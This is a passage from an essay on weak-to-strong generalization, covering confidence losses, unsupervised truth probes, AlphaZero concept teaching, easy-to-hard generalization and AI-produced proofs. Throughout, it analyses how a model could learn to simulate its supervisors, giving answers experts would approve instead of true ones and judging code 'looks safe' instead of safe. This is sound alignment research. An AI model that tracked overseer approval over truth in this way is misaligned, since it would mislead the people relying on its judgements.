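$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to case $x$ is "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The student's firm answer, $\hat f_t(x)$, is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The target here is a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's firm answer.

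Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.4 while the student gives it 0.8. Plain finetuning would pull the student down towards 0.4. If $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the student's 0.8 is treated as 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The student therefore becomes slightly more confident in the right answer.

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Once it reaches 0.5, the target can no longer fall on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's firm answer, however certain the supervisor is. The weak labels probably have most of their effect before then, by helping to determine which concept the student uses. The method resets the threshold for every batch so that half of the student's firm answers are "yes". This assumes that the two answers are equally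 common, and Burns and colleagues saw bad results from losses of this kind when the classes were very unbalanced.

With the confidence loss, students agreed with their supervisors much less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct labels more often than the weak labels it was trained on, so it had learned the intended concept better than it had learned the weak labels. The benefit depended on the size of the gap between student and supervisor, and smaller students did slightly worse than with plain finetuning.

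The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the supervisor correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, but the student is using the wrong concept and gives it only 0.3. If 0.3 counts as a firm "no", the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.23. The loss then pushes the student further from the right answer, even though the supervisor's label was good. If the student has instead become a human simulator, its firm answers match the supervisor's, so there is no disagreement to reinforce, and the loss only makes the student more certain of the supervisor's mistakes.

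The method has also failed in practice. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tried it in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, as the student. They used SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (reading comprehension that requires common sense).

| Test accuracy | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
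| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, plain finetuning | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor, GPT-2, with a PGR of −0.11 compared with 0.04 for plain finetuning. But when a better supervisor (Qwen-1.8B, 78.9% accuracy) labelled the same dataset for the same student, the confidence loss raised the student's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%. A plausible explanation is that GPT-2's labels were too poor to lead the student to the right concept early on, and the loss then reinforced whatever the student had learned instead. The study didn't check which concept that was.

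Lang and colleagues propose using the student's own answers more selectively. They train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, they train the student on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, this method raised accuracy to 68.6% on BoolQ and 83.3% on SciQ.

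But the student learns to make these estimates from other datasets with correct answers, and for a superhuman task, people could supply such answers only for questions they can judge. On those questions, the correct answer is usually also the one a person would approve of, so the student might learn to estimate whether a person would approve of an answer rather than whether it is correct, as in the vault problem. Lang and colleagues report that the estimates carry over to new subjects and harder questions, but people can still answer those questions.

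### Looking for the truth without labels

If labels reward imitation, one option is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a linear probe whose output behaves like the probability that a statement is true. Like Internal Coherence Maximization, CCS relies on consistency, but it works on the model's activations.

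CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It records the model's activations for both, and subtracts the average for each ending so that the final word itself is less conspicuous. The probe turns the activations into two probabilities, $p^+$ that "Yes" is true and $p^-$ that "No" is. Training minimises the sum over all questions of

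$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 and 0 for questions that contain the letter z, and 0 and 1 for those that don't. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would be 0, so the loss would be zero, the lowest possible. The theorem establishes only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express a given property, and training may not find it. Which property the probe picks up depends on what is prominent in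 the activations.

In their experiments at Google DeepMind, they gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance on the reviews. The two other methods had learned to detect the random word instead, and so had many of the CCS probes. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model still contained the information needed to classify the reviews.

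In a second experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. It gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random, and then asked for the model's own opinion. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. The effect was weaker in a model that had also been finetuned to follow instructions, and Alice had to repeat her view several times before it was as clear.

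This looks like a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's opinion. A third experiment is less open to that objection because Alice expressed no opinion on the final text. She disliked capitalism, so in the example questions she identified the topic of each text correctly unless it was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave the answer she would have given about companies, and they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting point. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

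Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency tests to have the same weakness. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. If the model had only a few such sets, researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. If one of the sets were "what a careful human expert believes", people would have trouble telling it from the truth in the cases where they need help.

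### Which rivals weak labels can rule out

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including probes and several kinds of prompting. In one experiment, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers altered one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When they added a statement that some character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting the solution in the past or future tense by less than 2.

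Another test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, chosen so that a statement's accuracy was unrelated to its political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, every method sorted the statements mainly by leaning. When the prompt was about factual accuracy, almost all of them still did, and the only exceptions were methods that combined many probes found by principal component analysis. Even a probe trained with correct labels on a separate set of easy statements tracked political leaning. Results were similar for online comments. When the prompt was about whether comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness.

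Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods follow whichever feature is most salient. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't measure salience separately. They infer that a character's agreement is more salient than punctuation from the fact that it did more damage, so the same results can't also test the explanation.

They did not test weak-to-strong finetuning either, and there are reasons to expect it to do better against these particular rival concepts. Political leaning was unrelated to accuracy in their data. If a weak supervisor labelled the statements with 80% accuracy and had no political bias, leaning would match only about half of its labels, so training would strongly penalize a model for predicting leaning. The same applies to a character's agreement when it is assigned at random. A politically biased supervisor would reduce this advantage, because its mistakes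 would correlate with leaning. However, training on weak labels cannot penalize a model for predicting the supervisor's own judgement, because that judgement matches every label.

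## Kinds of superhuman concept

How well weak labels could elicit a superhuman concept depends on what the labellers are missing. A reviewer who cannot read a million lines of code still knows what "safe" means. A chess player who has never thought of a certain strategy cannot even ask whether it applies. The word "superhuman" covers at least four situations:

| What people lack | Example | Test |
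|---|---|---|
| The capacity to apply a familiar concept to a very complex case | Whether a million-line program is safe | People judge small cases reliably, and their accuracy falls as the cases grow |
| The cues for sorting cases into a familiar category | Which of two blog posts a man wrote | Someone can check the answer in another way, such as by asking the author, but people do badly from the text alone |
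| A concept that they could learn | A strategic idea that AlphaZero uses and grandmasters do not | People fail at first, and succeed on new cases after lessons |
| A concept that they could not learn | A flaw that depends on thousands of details of a program at once and has no shorter description | People still fail after the best possible teaching |

People can name a concept like "safe" or "written by a man" in a question, but they can't name a concept they lack, so the labels alone would have to specify it.

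### Cases too complex to judge

People can usually tell whether a ten-line program deletes the wrong file. As programs grow, people lose track of the details and their labels get worse. A student trained on programs of all sizes therefore gets good labels for the small ones and has to extend the concept to the large ones. Some large programs also contain a fault that any reviewer would notice, and these overlapping cases can help the student learn hard patterns.

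However, people who judge small programs perfectly may still lack a concept needed to judge large ones, if large programs mostly fail in ways that small ones cannot. For example, two components can each be safe alone but dangerous together.

If people can define a concept exactly, they can replace the human judge with a program that applies the concept to cases of any length. Mathematicians now do this with proofs, but nobody has such a definition of "safe".

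### Cues that people miss

Wen and colleagues chose guessing an author's gender as a task on which language models are much better than people. They used the Blog Authorship Corpus, a collection of blog posts whose authors had reported their own gender. Each pair contained one post by a man and one by a woman, and the task was to pick the post more likely to be by the man.

Five annotators labelled 100 test pairs and got 60% right. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that predict one another, reached 79.7% without any human labels. Training on correct labels reached 80.5%. The annotators also labelled 48 training pairs for use as examples in a prompt, but only 53.8% of those labels were correct, and prompting with them did worse than ICM. Commercial chat models also did worse than ICM, despite their training on human feedback.

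The human score is a rough estimate. With 100 pairs, chance could easily move it ten points in either direction, though it is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points. The five annotators also may not be the best judges available.

The experiment is a poor test of weak labels because it used only 48 training labels. If the annotators' errors were random, each label would carry about 0.004 bits of information about the right answer, and all 48 together about 0.2 bits. Choosing between two equally plausible concepts takes one bit. Two thousand labels with 60% accuracy would carry about 58 bits, which might be plenty for a student that already had the concept.

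One could also object that the concept is not superhuman. Many people who write online say whether they are men or women, and the posts in the corpus came from public blogs, so the model may have trained on some of them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out contamination because the Llama models' pretraining data are not public, though they give some reasons to worry less about it.

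The objection is right about the concept, since the model sorts posts into a human category and only its accuracy is superhuman. But the data probably contain very few examples of people guessing authors' gender with 80% accuracy, so the model more likely learned the cues from the texts themselves than from examples of experts using them. If so, raw data can give a model a skill that no human has demonstrated, and make that skill salient enough to elicit without labels. As with the ImageNet photographs, however, people had already attached the category to much of the data.

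The boundary with new concepts is not sharp. If the model relies on a blend of common words too subtle for readers to notice, that blend might be a concept people lack. The category is still familiar, because people can check the answers without knowing about the blend.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero represents many human chess concepts even though it trained on no human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players do not have and tried to teach those concepts to grandmasters.

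They took two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, and kept only the positions in which the two preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something relevant late in its training. In each position, AlphaZero's search favours one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction $v$ in the network's activations. They looked for the simplest direction on which the preferred line scores at least as high as a rejected line at every step:

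$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and the rejected one. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, tends to leave most entries at zero. An all-zero vector would meet the condition as written, so a useful search has to exclude it. If a plan avoids something instead of pursuing it, the inequality is reversed.

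The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. With ten examples, it often found the direction for a type of piece almost as accurately as with the full dataset. When they strengthened the direction for a strategic theme inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that such directions influence its moves, whereas the earlier probing study had shown only a correlation.

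Many of the directions found in this way apply to a single position or describe something players already know, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on a small set of positions that exemplified the concept, then tested it on new ones. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

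The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. From each set they calculated a list of basic directions, which can be combined to approximate other directions. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's list approximated it better than the human list, however many basic directions they allowed. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. Because the filter compares positions that arise in games, it could still pass an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get the chance to use.

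Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then attempted puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Three of the grandmasters had 12 puzzles before studying the solutions and 12 after, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5. The fourth had 16 each time and went from 6 to 7. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52.

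These numbers are small, and no grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison. The players may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, so the second set may have been easier. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes, then played something else.

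It is also unclear how new the concepts were. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward, provokes a pawn into attacking it, and then retreats. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, which later makes a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the square it would have retreated to. Provoking pawn moves and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them in one plan seems to have been unfamiliar. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

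Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero often combines known ideas in ways that violate ordinary chess principles, for example by valuing space and active pieces over material. They suspect that human players learn early which ideas are relevant in which positions, whereas AlphaZero learns this on its own. Some of its superhuman concepts may therefore mostly concern when familiar ideas apply.

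The teachability filter probably also favoured concepts that are easy to elicit. The student had the same architecture as the final network and had been through much of the same training, so it may already have represented most of what a concept required. A concept it learned from a few positions was probably already faintly present in the student. Concepts that need something entirely new would be more likely to fail the test. Many of the 97.6% of candidates that the filter rejected were probably not useful concepts at all, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are hard to teach.

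Even the concepts that passed the filter might be hard to elicit with weak labels. The student learned from excellent labels, AlphaZero's own move probabilities. With a human player's labels, it might instead learn a more salient concept, such as "the move a grandmaster would play", although the intended concept is quick to learn from a good teacher. Fitting probes to the grandmasters' answers from before the lesson could test this. Including some concepts that the filter rejected would show whether the filter had made the task easier.

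### Concepts that nobody could learn

No experiment can prove that a concept is unlearnable, because there might always be a better way to teach it. One concept in the chess study was to play for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples, and the result fits either explanation.

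People might also use a concept they cannot learn. If a machine reliably detected a flaw in programs, programmers could give the flaw a number and refuse to run any program that had it. They would still depend on the machine to recognise the flaw, and somebody would first have to get the machine to report it.

Could weak labels do that? Suppose 200 out of 1,000 programs contain a flaw that no person could learn to recognise. Raters run each program and mark it "bad" if it crashes. Of the flawed programs, 30% crash during the test, compared with 5% of the others. The raters therefore mark 60 flawed programs and 40 sound ones as bad. (These figures are invented.)

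The student sees only the code and has to predict the mark. If it already represents the flaw, it can improve its predictions by giving flawed programs a 30% chance of a bad mark and the others 5%. It has then learned from the labels to use a concept that none of the raters has. The experimenters would have to compare the student's probabilities to see this. If it had to answer "good" or "bad", it would call every program good, since even a flawed one has only a 30% chance of a bad mark.

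Small changes to the example could spoil this:

- If the student also sees the crash reports, it can predict every mark from those and has no use for the flaw.
- If the raters judge programs by reading them, and flawed programs tend to look tidier, the flaw will be associated with good marks. A student could then learn to prefer it.

The student can pick out the concept only if the concept helps predict the labels beyond everything else the student can use, including the raters' visible reasons. If the student predicts each mark as well as it can from what a person would notice in the code, its errors must correlate with the flaw. Formally, the mutual information $I(W;C\mid R)$ must be greater than zero, where $W$ is the mark, $C$ the concept and $R$ everything else the student represents.

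Raters who judge only by what they notice cannot meet this condition if the student can represent everything they notice, because the flaw affects their marks only through what they notice. In this example, the labels carry information about the flaw only because the raters run the programs. Even then, the student learns only what crashes during a test. A flaw that causes damage a year later would not affect the labels.

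### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

If people lack a concept, a model can't learn it from their explanations. The model could learn it from raw data or from another model, or it might develop the concept through reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely.

AlphaZero started with random parameters, so reinforcement learning can produce new concepts. Whether it does so in language models, which start from pretraining, is more disputed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues, studies training with verifiable rewards, which is common in mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers. Such training makes models more likely to be right on a single attempt. But according to Wen and colleagues' summary of the findings, the base model can solve at least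 as many problems as the trained one, given enough attempts at each.

For example, suppose a base model is right in 1% of its attempts at each of 100 problems. With 256 attempts per problem, it will probably solve about 92 of them at least once. A trained model that always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20 is far better on one attempt and worse on 256. (These figures are also invented.)

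Yue and colleagues report that the trained models' reasoning lay within the range the base models could produce, and that this range often narrowed during training. They conclude that the base model limits what a trained model can do. But distillation, which trains a model on another model's reasoning, added new patterns. If they are right about reinforcement learning in general, it mostly makes existing abilities more salient, and a language model's superhuman concepts would have to come from pretraining or from another model.

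A later paper takes the opposite position in its title, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). A curriculum puts training tasks in order, usually from easy to hard, which might help when successes on the hard tasks are rare. Suppose a task takes five steps and the base model gets each step right one time in a hundred. It would complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts, so there would almost never be a success to reward. If the model practised single steps first, it would succeed once in a hundred attempts, and could become reliable at those steps before combining them.

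Someone who agrees with Yue and colleagues could reply that each step was already in the base model. The disagreement is then about whether a new combination of old steps counts as a new ability, much like the question about AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. A language model typically gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so saying that the base model could have produced an answer is informative only if one specifies the number of attempts.

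How a model learned a concept may affect how easily labels can elicit it. If a language model developed a concept through reinforcement learning, it would probably use the concept heavily in the tasks it was rewarded for, as AlphaZero uses its concepts in every game. But that training might never connect the concept with the words people use to ask questions, so the concept could still have low salience when the model answers them.

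### New mathematics in familiar terms

In 2026, language models produced proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. These proofs are an obvious place to look for concepts that people lack, but it helps to know first how well people have checked them.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing open problems. An unreleased model had found the arguments and then written each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every deduction.

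On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time. The proof exists both as a paper and as Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed in October that the paper and the code do not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

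OpenAI's next prize problem concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. The company claims to have proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is only half of the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists chosen by OpenAI said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. The physicists "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof that also exists.

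On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and no person has read all of it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent checking programs accept it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* notes that the Clay Institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider a prize.

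CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* reports that OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October and has since retracted some because of mistakes.

If the major proofs are correct, they are superhuman achievements, but they could all have been made with human concepts. People had posed the main problems in their own terms. The validity of a proof is also a human concept, but most of these proofs are too long for a person to judge reliably. The Lean checker judges them instead, so the results are little evidence about whether weak labels would have been enough.

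Some of the methods were familiar too. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. That suggests the proof mostly needed more labour. For the Riemann hypothesis, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* reports that Alpöge's timeline of the work includes determinants and theta lifts, both established tools. He admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved, but that doesn't show it is beyond humans in general.

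In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) observes that the models used counterexamples to settle almost all of the most famous problems they had solved by August, although they can also prove difficult statements. A single object that violates a conjecture is enough to refute it, and people can follow a description of that object without sharing whatever ideas led to it.

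A model can use a new concept even when its output contains only familiar terms. AlphaZero's moves can all be written in standard chess notation, but nobody could list its concepts by reading them. A Lean proof has to define every term it uses, so any concept that appears in it has a definition in terms of accepted mathematics, though that definition might be far too long for anyone to grasp. The model may also have found the proof using ideas that don't appear in it.

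The AlphaZero study suggests a way to look for new concepts in the code. Mathematicians value definitions that shorten many other arguments. Researchers could search the 17 million lines for unfamiliar definitions that do this, teach them to number theorists, and see whether they help with new problems. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell whether the proof contains new concepts or applies old ones at enormous length.

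### Concepts without words

Ideas that never reach the written proof might still be detectable inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a recent paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a method called the Jacobian lens for finding concepts that the model is ready to put into words. As Bownds (2026) describes it in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the method measures how much each internal activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the concepts it finds form a small, privileged set that the model can report and reason with flexibly, while most of its processing is automatic and inaccessible.

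This bears only indirectly on concepts that people lack. The lens identifies activations by their effect on what the model writes, so it is best suited to concepts that have words. A concept without a word might show up as a faint influence on many words, or not at all. If it lay outside the privileged set, the model might use it without being able to describe it, and asking the model questions would be a poor way to elicit it. But most of what lies outside that set is probably routine, such as keeping track of grammar. The lens might help researchers decide where to look for a concept without words, but they would need another method to recognise one.

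## Whether alignment needs concepts that humans lack

Perhaps nobody will need to elicit a superhuman concept. To keep a superhuman system safe, people mostly need good answers to questions they can already ask. Burns and colleagues list four: whether an action puts people in danger, whether a statement is true, whether an action faithfully follows a user's instruction, and whether some code has serious vulnerabilities or is safe to run. This suggests a reply to the worry about superhuman tasks:

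1. What people need to elicit for alignment is honesty, safety, instruction-following and code security.
2. These are human concepts, and they are salient in language models because human text is full of them.
3. A model extends them correctly to cases that people cannot judge.
4. So no superhuman concept has to be salient.

The assistant might still use concepts that people lack, such as a type of flaw with no human name, to judge whether its million-line program is safe. But people would only have to elicit that judgment.

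Premise 1 requires fairly little. Ideally, Burns and colleagues want to elicit a judgement robust enough to use as a reward in further training. At a minimum, they think people could question the model by hand and use the answers to look for a better method. Premise 2 fits the prompting results, in which the largest models needed only a few examples. Premise 3 is the weakest part of the reply.

Burns and colleagues rely on something close to premises 2 and 3 together. One assumption of their alignment plan is that "the concepts we care about are natural to future AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They want the model to have a concept such as honesty and to extend it to new cases as people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. The concept must also be natural enough to the model that people can elicit it. They add that the plan's assumptions may not hold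 by default and need testing.

### "Safe" and "looks safe to an expert"

Here is an invented case. Experts label 10,000 programs as safe or unsafe to run. No program is longer than 1,000 lines, the experts take as long as they need, and every label is correct. At least two concepts fit all the labels:

- **Safe:** running the program does no serious harm.
- **Looks safe to an expert:** an expert who spends a week on the program finds nothing seriously wrong with it.

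A model trained on these labels then has to judge a program with a million lines. One part of the program writes dates in a new format. Another part, hundreds of thousands of lines away, deletes backups more than a year old, but still reads dates in the old format. From next January it will misread every date and delete every backup. An expert can read perhaps 20,000 lines in a week, or 2% of the program. If the expert picks lines at random, the chance of reading both relevant lines is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. A real expert would search more cleverly, but could easily miss the connection and judge the program safe.

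If the labels had contained experts' mistakes, they would have favoured the second concept, which is a version of the human simulator from the vault problem. Here the labels are perfect, so they fit both concepts equally well, and the model's choice depends on what it learned before. Premise 2 does not settle that choice, because the writing that makes "safe" salient also contains a great deal about what experts look for and conclude.

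But human writing contains evidence that the two concepts differ. Accident reports, product recalls and security warnings describe things that experts approved and that later caused harm. A model that predicts such texts well has probably learned that safety depends on what happens, not on what anyone thought beforehand. This is the best argument for premise 3, but it shows only that the model can tell the concepts apart, and finetuning on short programs does not favor the right one.

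The experts could also insert hidden flaws into large programs and label those programs unsafe. But this covers only the kinds of flaw they can think of, as with the hacked camera in the vault problem.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Researchers test something like premise 3 by training a model on correctly labelled easy cases and testing it on hard ones, which they call easy-to-hard generalization. The most encouraging result came early. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used four collections of questions, ranging from primary-school science to college-level science and mathematics. They defined the supervision gap recovered as

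$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to what the model trained on, and "untrained" is the same model answering without any examples. Unlike PGR, this measure does not involve a weaker model.

With eight or ten easy examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. It recovered less when the examples were further in difficulty from the test questions. On college science questions, it recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples elicit a general tendency to answer truthfully, which works at any level of difficulty.

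Third-graders cannot answer college questions, so a model that had learned to answer like a third-grader would have failed this test. The result is therefore evidence that the model did not learn "what a third-grader would answer". It does not show whether the model learned the truth or "what an expert would answer", because experts also wrote the answer key for the college questions. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no human effort could produce reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific problems.

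Results were worse in chess. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on the correct first moves of easy puzzles, using ratings based on how well people do on lichess.org. They capped the training puzzles' ratings at different levels, from 800 to 1300. Finetuning improved the models on average, often even on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, it didn't help and sometimes made the models slightly worse.

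The paper's two example puzzles, one easy and one hard, suggest a possible reason. The answer to the easy puzzle, rated 695, is a queen capture that gives check, while the answer to the hard one, rated 2253, is a queen move that captures nothing. If easy puzzles often have forceful answers, "the best move" and "the most forceful move" would be the same in most of the training data but differ on the hardest puzzles. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation.

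In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) question how general the favourable result is. They defined difficulty by what models get wrong, using the published scores of thousands of language models on six sets of questions. They fitted a standard formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about a 12% chance when the question is two units harder. The researchers sorted the questions in each set into ten groups by difficulty, finetuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others.

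The gains were mostly confined to groups of similar difficulty. Accuracy fell as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew, in some cases below that of the model before finetuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring easy groups but quickly got worse in the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones. These results may differ from those of Hase and colleagues partly because Kordi and colleagues used models that had already been trained to follow instructions, so finetuning probably had less left to elicit.

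Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and question length, generally correlated weakly with how difficult questions were for the models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty in one set of mathematics problems, and most were far weaker. Kordi and colleagues think this explains some of the earlier success, because the questions people call easy and the ones they call hard overlap in difficulty for models.

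People can only label cases they find easy. If many of those cases are hard for models, people can give a model correct labels for both its easy and hard cases, which would help in supervising superhuman systems. But this overlap between what is easy for people and hard for models may disappear for the cases that matter most. For example, a program with a million lines is harder than a short one for people and probably for models too.

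Generalization also seems to depend on whether the model has to write solutions or judge them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that models finetuned to write solutions to easy mathematics problems lost accuracy on hard ones. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary, reward models, which only judge solutions, could generalize from easy problems to hard ones. This favours the reply, since all four of its targets are judgements.

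Results from 2026 are mixed:

- *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with seven billion parameters on easy tasks in a simulated web shop. Its score on hard tasks rose by 60.1 points.
- *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on short planning problems helped with longer ones under every method except plain finetuning. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or negative, although a two-stage training programme improved it considerably.
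- Canavan and colleagues fitted a linear probe to true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, where chance is 50%. In the 8B version, the figure was 67%.

The probe result is the closest to the worked case, because a concept fitted to trivial arithmetic carried over to code security, and did so much better in the larger model. But the same kind of probe tracked political leaning instead of accuracy on the PolitiFact statements. The planning result suggests another risk, that a large program may fail in ways that small programs never do, so the model would have to recognise danger in an unfamiliar form. Training on small programs may still help if a large program is just a longer version of a small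 one.

People could label the unfamiliar cases as best they can, but a student trained on those labels may do worse than its supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label pictures with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the strong student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. They improved on this by training the student on labels from several supervisors and letting it learn how much to rely on each. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it had no correct labels to go by. If human experts all shared a blind spot, the student would have no more accurate supervisor to rely on.

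All of these experiments needed somebody to know the answers to the hard cases. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that the evidence for rewards that do not depend on people judging each answer comes mostly from mathematics and code, where outcomes are easy to check. Elsewhere, people might break a hard judgement into smaller ones they can make, then use the combined result to check whether the model has generalized correctly. Bowkis and colleagues describe several such proposals and say it is unclear whether these work on the research tasks their paper addresses. In the worked case, each of the two relevant lines is harmless alone, so a check that divides the program into parts would also have to look for interactions between the parts.

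### Natural abstractions

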